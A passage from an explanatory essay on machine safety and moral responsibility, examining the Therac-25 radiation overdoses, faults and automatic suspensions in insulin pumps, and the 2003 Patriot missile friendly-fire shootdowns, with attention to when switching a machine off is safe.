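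A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient would get an enormous dose. Any machine with both electron and X-ray modes has this basic hazard.

Manufacturers traditionally used interlocks, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

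### The editing fault

The program treated a prescription as complete once the cursor had reached the bottom line of the screen. It then looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but the routine that did this ran several times in a row and, because of a programming mistake, checked only on its first run.

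If an operator changed the mode after that first run and got back to the bottom line within the eight seconds, the screen displayed the new mode but the beam settings were still those for the old one. A separate part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to match. A quick correction from X-rays to electrons therefore put the turntable in the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength. The software seems to have had no check that the turntable and beam settings matched.

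The Therac-20 contained the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had noticed that it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Texas accidents, he traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing. Leveson and Turner explain that nobody was in danger because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The error was lethal on the Therac-25 because AECL had left out that hardware.

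### One treatment at Tyler

On 21 March 1986 a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour from his back. He had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electrons. The operator placed him face down on the table, left the shielded room and sat down at the console.

She typed fast from long practice and entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she pressed B to turn the beam on.

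After a moment the machine shut down. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause", and the dose monitor showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. A sheet on the side of the machine explained Malfunction 54 only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The only other clue was the dose reading, which was misleadingly low because the beam was so intense that it had saturated the sensors.

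The operator pressed P to proceed. She could resume with one key because Malfunction 54 caused only a "pause". The machine's other kind of halt, a "suspend", required a full reset. *The Operator Interface*, another sidebar, reports that stops were common and mostly unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought it virtually impossible to overdose anyone.

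The man on the table felt a thump and heat, as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam came on again, and he felt a shock in his arm. The operator had no working video or sound from the room that day, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

Simulations later suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. A physician suspected an electric shock and sent him home, and the staff treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later.

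### Whether a better stop would have helped

Without the P key the man would have escaped the second exposure, but he might well have died anyway. Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction for a patient with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran in without resuming the treatment, but radiation injury to his brain still killed him within three weeks.

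The automatic shutoff took about 0.3 seconds, and by then the beam had already harmed the patient. The first two of the five conditions for a useful stop were not met, because nobody noticed the danger or had time to act. A faster automatic stop could have helped, and AECL eventually added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse.

A stop that was harder to override might also have reduced some of the injuries. At Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the screen showed "no dose" and the operator resumed the treatment four times. That November, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment. AECL instead cut the permitted restarts from five to three, so the Tyler operator could still press P to resume treatment.

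### Unpredicted or unpredictable?

Nobody predicted the Therac-25's overdoses, but that excuses its makers only if the overdoses were unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have foreseen them by taking reasonable care with the methods available.

The software did not learn or change with use. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator to repeat her keystrokes, and with practice he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The fault appeared only when someone finished editing within eight seconds, so longer testing at the engineer's pace would not have found it. Testers can estimate how often a machine fails only if they use it as its users do.

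The second overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During set-up, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable whenever the counter was not zero. But the counter could not hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. If people press the button at random moments, the chance of this is 1 in 256, and a tester who tried 100 times would have a 68 per cent chance of missing the fault. A programmer who read the code looking for this kind of fault could have found it without running the machine.

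Prediction was harder than that suggests. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whom Leveson and Turner quote, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on what an operator does at a precise moment. The machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. After the accidents, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the most critical code. He found no faulty paths in the functions that controlled scanning and beam energy, but he could not be very confident in them because the code was so complex and he had so little time.

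AECL could have prevented the deaths without finding the editing fault, which even a careful company might have missed. It needed to know that a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position would be disastrous, and it did know this. Its 1983 safety analysis listed "Computer selects wrong energy" and "Computer selects wrong mode" as possible events. It gave them probabilities of 10<sup>−11</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup> without justifying either figure, and it left out software errors. An interlock would have worked whatever caused the mismatch. When the consultant could not vouch for the scanning and energy code, AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer, and it could have followed the same reasoning in 1983.

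*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) explains that the designers of a self-driving car cannot write a complete specification of what it should do, because city streets are too varied and keep changing. AECL's engineers had an easier task, because they could have written the crucial requirement in one sentence: the X-ray beam must never turn on unless the X-ray equipment is in place.

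### What AECL knew, and when

Whatever excuse AECL had at the start became weaker with each injury.

| Overdose | What happened to the patient | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Told the hospital's physicist that the beam could not come on unspread |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November | A faulty switch on the turntable |
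| Yakima, December 1985 | Tissue death, which surgeons later repaired | Impossible, and apparently no similar cases elsewhere |
| Tyler, March 1986 | Paralysis; died after five months | Impossible; perhaps an electrical fault at the hospital |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | A software fault, once Hager had reproduced it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer | A second software fault |

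After Hamilton, AECL replaced the switch arrangement and claimed the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. Yet it told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. The Marietta patient sued in November 1985, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL administrators must have known about her case from then on. Three months later, the company told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

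AECL's engineers may have sincerely believed that an overdose was impossible. They had tried and failed to reproduce the malfunctions. But failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it does not exist, especially when patients in different cities have similar burns.

The decisive way to switch off the Therac-25 was to withdraw it from routine use. The FDA and the Canadian government told AECL to recommend this in February 1987, after all six overdoses had happened. Withdrawing the machine after the Hamilton accident would have prevented four of them, and withdrawing it after the second Tyler accident would have prevented one. It would also have interrupted other patients' cancer treatment, and Leveson and Turner admit that there is no simple answer about when to forbid a device that also saves lives. But hospitals could not weigh these risks for themselves while AECL was telling them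 that nobody else had reported an injury.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that accountability was weakening in societies that depend on computers. One reason was the problem of many hands, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains as the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that several people caused. Another was the habit of treating software bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault. Nissenbaum did not think either reason excused anyone.

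Many people were involved in the Therac-25 accidents. The Tyler operator pressed the keys, and people in her position are easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", which AIhub explains as one that absorbs blame when an automated system fails. But the operator does not meet the knowledge condition, because her training, her experience and the screen all gave her reason to think that resuming was safe.

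The hospital at Tyler was careless to treat a patient without working video or sound, although fixing them would not have prevented the first exposure. Its physicist did more than anyone to find the fault. The FDA had let the Therac-25 onto the market because it was substantially equivalent to an existing product, and US rules did not then require hospitals to report accidents. After declaring the machine defective in May 1986, the FDA let clinics keep using it under interim instructions, so the agency bears some responsibility for the last overdose.

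One person wrote the software over several years and left little documentation. A timing mistake is an ordinary error, and how much blame he deserves depends partly on whether he knew his code would replace the interlocks. The managers who approved the design had the authority to keep the interlocks and good reason to know why earlier machines had them.

When many people contribute to a harm, there is a responsibility gap only if all of them have an excuse. Everyone at AECL might arguably have had one for the harm to the Marietta patient, if each person reasonably relied on someone else's checks. But by the time the Tyler patients were harmed, the company knew of one serious injury and one lawsuit and had still not investigated properly. Some of its staff therefore had no excuse and deserved blame, even if it may be impossible to say how to divide that blame among them.

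The argument that bugs are inevitable is an even weaker defense of AECL. Leveson and Turner agree that "there will always be another bug", and this may excuse a programmer for imperfect code. But anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to let a patient's life depend on software alone. Engineers have been slow to accept this. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those backups.

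The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against reducing responsibility to liability, and the Therac-25 lawsuits show why. The Marietta patient and the family of the last Yakima patient both settled out of court, long before today's product liability rules for software existed. In one of the Therac-25 cases, lawyers tried to question the programmer under oath, but the parties settled first. None of the AECL employees who testified could say what training or experience the programmer had.

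## Automated insulin delivery: when switching off is itself dangerous

Switching off the Therac-25 stopped it from harming the patient further, but switching off an insulin pump can kill its wearer, who depends on the insulin it delivers. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the cells, and people with type 1 diabetes do not make enough of it. Too little insulin makes their glucose climb too high (hyperglycaemia), which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, if it stays high. Too much makes their glucose drop too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures or loss of consciousness.

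### How the system chooses a dose

In a closed-loop system, a sensor measures the wearer's glucose, a control program forecasts where it is heading, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes. *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*, a press release from the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care, describes software called Control-IQ+ that forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. The pump's small motor pushes insulin from a cartridge into the tissue under the skin, either as a slow background flow, called basal insulin, or as a larger dose all at once, called a bolus.

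Suppose a woman's glucose is 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and falling by 2 every minute. At that rate it will be 90 in half an hour, so the program might reduce the basal flow. If her glucose were rising just as fast, the forecast would be 210, above the usual target range of 70 to 180, and the program would give more insulin. Real forecasts are more complicated than a straight line. According to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, they also account for "insulin on board", the insulin already in the body that is still working.

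The pump is an autonomous machine in the modest sense, because the wearer does not approve each adjustment. Nobody at Tandem can predict what dose it will give her at three in the morning, because that depends on things like what she ate for supper and how much she exercised. Some of the possible doses are dangerous, unlike AlphaGo's moves, and the company knows this even though it cannot predict when the pump will give one.

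### What the trials measured

People accept this risk because the pumps work well. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a six-month trial in which researchers randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 or over, to Tandem's Control-IQ system or sensor-augmented pump therapy. The latter uses a sensor and a pump but no program that closes the loop between them. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61 to 71 per cent in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59 per cent in the control group. The closed-loop group also spent less time in hypoglycaemia, and everyone completed the study.

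Ten percentage points amount to 2.4 more hours in range every day, a big improvement that still leaves about seven hours a day outside the range. Later trials found a similar gain. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 points (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97). The evidence on daytime lows is weaker, since the pooled reduction in time below 70 mg/dL was only 0.22 points and the interval included zero.

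These trials can show that a system is better on average, but they are too small to reveal rare faults. In 2025 Tandem found a fault that affected more than 17,700 pumps, according to MedTech Dive, and the company knew of four serious injuries from it, or about one for every 4,400 pumps. Even if all 168 people in the trial had worn a pump with this fault, the chance of seeing one such injury would have been less than 4 per cent. The estimate is rough because people do not report every injury, but a trial of this size could easily miss the fault, just as testers who run Machine B a few times may hear only the tune.

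Trial participants may also be better than most people at handling the equipment. In another study, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, the researchers screened 114 people and randomised 86. Fifteen of those not randomised had not successfully completed a practice period. Excluding them is sensible in a trial, but it leaves little evidence about what happens when someone who struggles with the pump has to respond to an alarm.

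### Why stopping does not undo an overdose

Insulin that a pump has already delivered keeps lowering glucose after the pump stops. Switching the pump off only withholds the next dose, which may be small compared with the last one.

Stopping a pump offsets little of a large overdose it has already delivered. Participants in one small study of insulin suspension used an average of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. If half of this is basal insulin, the background flow is a little under 0.9 units an hour. Suppose the pump mistakenly gives this person a bolus of 10 units when they need none, and somebody notices at once and stops the pump for two hours. This withholds about 1.75 units, so the person still has to eat or drink sugar to counter more than 8 units of the overdose.

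Stopping the pump for too long causes the opposite problem. A short stop is usually safe. An early review, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, reports only mild hyperglycaemia and minimal ketones (the acids that build up in ketoacidosis) after temporary suspensions. But if the wearer gets no insulin from another source, her glucose will keep rising. A stopped pump is therefore safe only for a limited time, whereas the usual idea of a safe state assumes a machine like a lathe, which stays safe for as long as it is off.

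### An off switch that needs a forecast

Low-glucose suspend was the first automatic off switch for insulin pumps. If glucose fell below a set limit and the wearer did not respond to the alarm, the pump stopped basal insulin for up to two hours. This was useful because a person with very low glucose may be unconscious. But it stopped insulin only after glucose was low, so it could make the episode less severe but not prevent it.

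Predictive low-glucose suspend acts earlier. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes the rule used by Medtronic's MiniMed 640G pump. The wearer sets a low limit. The pump stops basal insulin if their glucose is within 70 mg/dL of that limit and the program predicts it will come within 20 mg/dL of the limit in the next 30 minutes. If the wearer does nothing, delivery resumes after two hours at most.

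In this example, she has set the limit at 60 mg/dL and her glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL every minute. The timeline compares a predictive pump with one that waits for the limit, to show what the forecast adds.

| Time | Her glucose if nobody acts | What the pumps do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 110 | The forecast for half an hour ahead is 80, so the predictive pump stops |
| 30 minutes | 80 | The predictive pump has already withheld half an hour of insulin |
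| 50 minutes | 60 | The other pump stops |
| 120 minutes | Low | The predictive pump resumes, if it has not done so already |
| 170 minutes | Low | The other pump resumes |

Low glucose lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, according to the early review of closed-loop systems. If her glucose became low at 50 minutes and stayed low, she would reach two hours of low glucose at 170 minutes, just as the second pump started giving her insulin again. The predictive pump stops giving insulin 50 minutes earlier, and in that time the lack of new insulin may be enough to level off the fall in her glucose.

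The head start depends on how fast her glucose is falling. If it falls by $r$ mg/dL a minute in a straight line, the pump stops this many minutes before she reaches the limit:

$$t = \min\left(30 + \frac{20}{r},\ \frac{70}{r}\right)$$

She gets 50 minutes of warning when her glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, but only 23 minutes when it is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute.

Predictive suspension is an off switch that depends on prediction, but the program only has to predict the patient's glucose level half an hour ahead. It does not need to know whether her glucose is falling because she has been running or because she has given herself too much insulin. Predicting that one number is far easier than predicting everything that will happen to her overnight, and it is enough to make stopping the insulin useful.

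It is hard to judge whether a particular stop was right. If the pump stops and her glucose never becomes low, the stop may have prevented a low, or the forecast may have been wrong. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, the small study that supplied the average insulin dose, examined 52 suspensions in ten people. None was associated with hypoglycaemia. This is limited evidence that the stops worked, because the researchers had selected suspensions in which nobody needed extra carbohydrate, and they could not see what would have happened to the same people on the same nights without the stop.

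Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing groups of people. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, identified 11 studies of low-glucose suspend and its predictive version, ten of them randomised trials. The studies had 1,130 participants in total and lasted between two weeks and a year. Manufacturers paid for five of the trials and gave other support to three more, so the results call for some caution. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* concludes that the predictive version reduces the frequency of hypoglycaemia more effectively.

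The ten-person study gives better evidence of how much harm a stop does. The suspensions lasted 41 minutes on average. Among those that lasted at least 20 minutes and had a clear turning point, glucose rose by an average of about 23 mg/dL. Someone whose glucose had dropped to 80 would end up at about 103, still comfortably in range. As in the earlier arithmetic on stopping, supervisors can tolerate many false alarms when each stop does so little harm. Individual stops varied a lot around these averages, however, and their length had a standard deviation of 37 minutes.

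### When the pump stops for no reason

Other automatic stops have injured people. In July 2025 Tandem wrote to owners of its t:slim X2 pump about a wiring problem in the speaker. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice, the problem can trigger an error that stops insulin delivery and leaves the pump unusable. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice for the smaller Tandem Mobi describes a similar problem. The Mobi's software checks the current through the motor that makes the pump vibrate during alerts. If the software wrongly detects a fault, the pump stops delivering insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor and the phone app.

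The speaker and vibration motor help to warn the wearer and do not deliver insulin. Tandem's engineers may have thought that a pump without a working alarm was too dangerous to leave running. But they guarded against a possible missed warning by withholding a drug that the wearer certainly needed. Mobi wearers also lost the glucose readings from their pump just when they had to manage without it.

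A later Mobi fault caused many more injuries. According to an FDA announcement that November, reported by Newsroom America (2026), some pumps gave false alarms about blocked insulin flow. The pumps then suspended delivery until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery.

Blockage alarms and predictive suspension both stop insulin automatically, and both will sometimes do so by mistake. If the user is asleep, a mistaken predictive suspension ends by itself within two hours, but a false blockage alarm leaves her without insulin until she wakes up. A useful off switch for an insulin pump therefore needs a safe way to restart the pump when nobody responds.

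Some faults do harm while the pump keeps running. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* notice on the Omnipod 5, a pump worn stuck to the skin, describes a small tear in the internal tubing that lets insulin leak out before it reaches the body, sometimes with no alarm. A separate FDA recall notice with the same title concerns a tear in the tube just above the skin. The wearer might notice a wet patch or the smell of insulin, or she might notice nothing. In that case, the first of the five conditions for a useful stop fails, because nobody knows that anything is wrong.

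Sensors can fail too. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice says that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors gave readings lower than the wearer's real glucose. People might respond by eating too much or skipping insulin. If a pump relied on such a sensor, predictive suspension could withhold insulin from someone whose glucose was already high.

| Device | Fault | What happened to the insulin | Reported injuries | Reported deaths |
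|---|---|---|---|---|
| t:slim X2, July 2025 | Speaker wiring | Pump stopped for good | 59 | 0 |
| Tandem Mobi, October 2025 | False motor failure | Pump stopped for good | 4 serious | 0 |
| Tandem Mobi, November 2026 | False blockage alarm | Pump stopped until restarted | 1,248 serious | 0 |
| Omnipod 5, March 2026 | Leak inside the pump | Some never reached the body | 476 serious | 0 |
| Omnipod, May 2026 | Leak at the skin | Some never reached the body | 24 serious | 0 |
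| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, to January 2026 | Readings too low | People might skip or delay it | 860 serious | 7 |

The totals show that mistaken stops can injure many people. They do not show which device is most dangerous, because different numbers of people use each one and a company may count injuries that the fault did not cause. An engineer who assumed that stopping was always the cautious choice would have built the behaviour that led to the three Tandem recalls in the table.

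### Switching off the automation and keeping the insulin

For some faults, turning off only the automated dosing is better than stopping the pump. In February 2025 Tandem discovered that one version of its software could misjudge glucose trends after the sensor temporarily lost its connection. If the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, the pump might give too much insulin or too little. Tandem phoned the customers who had the 85 affected pumps. It told them to turn off Control-IQ+, the automated dosing feature, immediately but to keep using the pump, which would deliver insulin at the rates they had programmed (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*, 2025).

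Switching off the automation removes the unpredictable part of the machine but leaves the pump delivering the insulin that keeps the wearer alive. Judging by the Control-IQ trial, the wearer might then spend two or three fewer hours a day with their glucose in the target range.

Switching off the automation might harm her more if she has come to depend on it. The people in the control group managed their diabetes without it throughout the trial. Someone who has left the adjustments to a program for five years may be out of practice, and the rates programmed into her pump may no longer suit her. If so, the harm from switching off grows with every year that the system works well. The trial did not measure this, because it did not take the automation away from people who were used to it.

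New software can also bring new faults. The FDA attributes the 2025 problem with glucose trends to a "software design change". The number 255 is the largest whole number that fits in one byte of computer memory and was also the limit of the counter that failed on the Therac-25, but this may be a coincidence. In August 2025, Tandem began another recall over a software defect in pumps used with the Dexcom G7 glucose sensor. RegDataLab (2025) puts the number of units at 122,958. One of the affected software versions for the Mobi was 7.9.0.1. In October, the company told Mobi owners with older software to install 7.9.0.2, partly to deal with the false motor failures.

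A wearer has good reason to install a correction like this, but she may learn little about the new version from the record of the previous one. She has no practical way to test it herself, so she has to rely on the company to find out what else has changed.

### The surgical robot

Designers of surgical robots can rely even less on stopping the machine. Suppose a robot detects a fault while it is holding a blood vessel closed. If it lets go, the patient bleeds. If it freezes, a surgeon may have trouble reaching the wound, and if it carries on, the fault may injure the patient. Whether a stop is safe depends on what the robot was doing just before it stopped and on whether someone is ready to take over.

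Ben Byford, a contributor to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, raises a similar worry about self-driving cars. He suggests it may be safer if a car never hands control to its occupant, or at least never does so at short notice, because people are unlikely to stay alert during the ride. A surgeon at the console should be more attentive than a passenger, but she still needs the right instruments within reach and enough time to understand the situation.

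Adam Poulsen thinks that a surgical robot probably should not make ethical decisions during an operation. He would give robots only "limited moral freedom", allowing them to make such decisions only in situations that people had specified in advance. A robot caring for an elderly person might use this freedom to adapt to her values. In surgery, he argues, an ethical decision could disrupt the robot's main task and physically harm the patient, so designers should focus on making the robot safe.

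Poulsen is right that nobody wants a robot to start weighing values halfway through an incision, but designing it to be safe also requires ethical decisions, which the designers have to make before the operation. They must decide whether the robot should freeze, let go or finish the movement when it detects a fault, and each choice exposes patients to a different risk. Tandem's engineers made such a decision when they programmed a pump to stop delivering insulin if its vibration motor seemed faulty. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the paper, want the people who designed and built a machine to take the blame for its unethical behaviour. That position is easiest to defend for choices like these, which the designers made deliberately and with plenty of time.

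### What the maker, the doctor and the patient each owe

The recall notices leave much of the work to the patient. Depending on the device, she has to look up serial or lot numbers, install software, keep her phone's notifications on and carry a backup way to take insulin. After a malfunction, she has to silence the alarm, switch to her backup and keep checking her blood sugar. Her doctor is supposed to tell her which backup to use and help if she runs out of pumps.

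These requests are reasonable because only the patient is always there, but they assume that she can carry them out. The t:slim X2 is for people aged two and over. A two-year-old cannot respond to an error message, so the duty passes to a parent, who has to sleep. An adult patient may also be asleep, or too ill to think clearly, so a maker who relies on a prompt response should expect that some people will not give one.

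The patient also needs to know what to look for. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, first wrote to customers about the internal leak on 12 March 2026. On 10 April it wrote again, adding more lots and making clear that users might not be able to detect the defect. A woman who trusted the alarms between the two letters, and whose pump leaked silently, would not meet the knowledge condition for blame. Nor would her doctor if he had only the first letter.

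The manufacturer is in a much better position to know, because it receives reports about thousands of pumps and can notice a pattern that looks like bad luck to any one patient. Its duty to prevent harm becomes stronger as those reports arrive. The FDA put most of these recalls in its most serious class, which reflects the danger to patients and does not establish that anyone was careless. Tandem corrected the false motor failures when it had reports of only four serious injuries. The number of serious injuries reported for the false blockage alarms had reached 1,248 by 28 October 2026. Whether anyone at the company deserves blame for those injuries depends on when the reports first showed that the alarms were false and how many people were hurt after that date.

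## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot air-defence battery, like an insulin pump, protects people only while it is working. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriots intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, but on 2 April Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

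### How a Patriot fires

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles and so on. The computer uses an object's flight path and its response, if any, to a radio challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so it still fires if the crew is inattentive. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

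The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles come in too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception.

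### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches during the flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

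The pilot began his descent towards his base in Kuwait from about 18,000 feet. A nearby Patriot battery was on duty to detect ballistic missiles. Its computer also checked for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, using criteria broad enough to cover the many types in use around the world. The silent aircraft descending towards the battery met those criteria, so the crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them.

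The crew challenged the Tornado by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. The battery could send only the encrypted challenge, because nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in that mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery.

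The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado, and they fired. The rules allowed this as self-defence. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

By this account, a person chose to fire, so the Tornado shootdown is not a simple case of a machine acting alone. Human approval failed as a safeguard because almost all the crew's information came from the machine, which was not true of the human in the original off-switch game.

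Having two operators did not help either. Tim Carey of Raytheon, the main contractor, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that in a heavy battle both soldiers have "exactly the same display up" and confirm targets together. This guards against one of them misreading the display, but not against errors in the display itself.

### Standby

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Ding (2024) reports in *Machine Failing* that nobody was hurt.

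According to Hawley, batteries were told to put their launchers on standby in response to the Tornado shootdown. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready again. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot. Hawley does not say who decided this or whether it covered every battery.

Other accounts support him on the battery that shot down White. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television station's investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, describes an order to ready the battery's launchers moments before they fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes US Central Command's summary, in which the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status".

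White was flying back to his aircraft carrier with another F/A-18 when the Patriots' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false tracks. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which agreed. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the supposed missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Central Command found that these reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

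The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley thinks the director meant only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and only standby was keeping them from firing, so the first available launcher fired at once. Its interceptors were a new type that finds the target with its own seeker, and they found White's aircraft instead of the ballistic missile. The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch, which matches Hawley's account of the order's effect but not of the director's intention.

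Agreement between batteries is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, and Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles. Suppose a battery mistakes one sortie in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. It will raise 41 false alarms and 9 true ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms will be false. If a second battery makes independent mistakes at the same rate, the expected number of false alarms raised by both is only about 0.04, and an alarm that both raise is almost certainly real. But if the same interference fools both, 82 per cent of the alarms they agree on will still be false.

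### Why the launchers came back on

Standby is an off switch, and it works well against accidental launches when nothing seems to be happening. But commanders will lift it as soon as they see a threat, and a false missile looks like a threat, so the remedy failed in the situation it was meant for. Standby also left the tactical director with one order that both prepared the launchers and fired them.

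If the batteries had also switched to semi-automatic mode, readying the launchers would not have fired them. This is like turning off an insulin pump's automated dosing while keeping the insulin. But a crew facing a ballistic missile may not have time to work through an interception, whereas the pump's wearer has time to work out a dose.

Leaving the launchers off would also have carried a risk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles hurt anyone or did any damage. In 1991 a Patriot had failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding notes that the Patriot's computer had lost precision because it had run for so long without a reboot. A reboot would have helped,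 but the battery could not have intercepted missiles while it was restarting.

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, banned them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the ban took the Patriot out of action. The ban did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but that was luck and doesn't show that the ban was a good decision when the Air Force made it.

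Other remedies would have left the protection in place. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Crews already had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft. An IFF check might have saved the Tornado, but probably not White, because the computer was tracking a missile that did not exist.

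### Trusting the machine

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was also worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. After 1991, the Army had cut their training and put less experienced people at the consoles. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and soldiers could qualify by performing a procedure correctly without learning when to doubt the computer. The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but found that they had been taught to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training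 had not focused on recognising false alarms.

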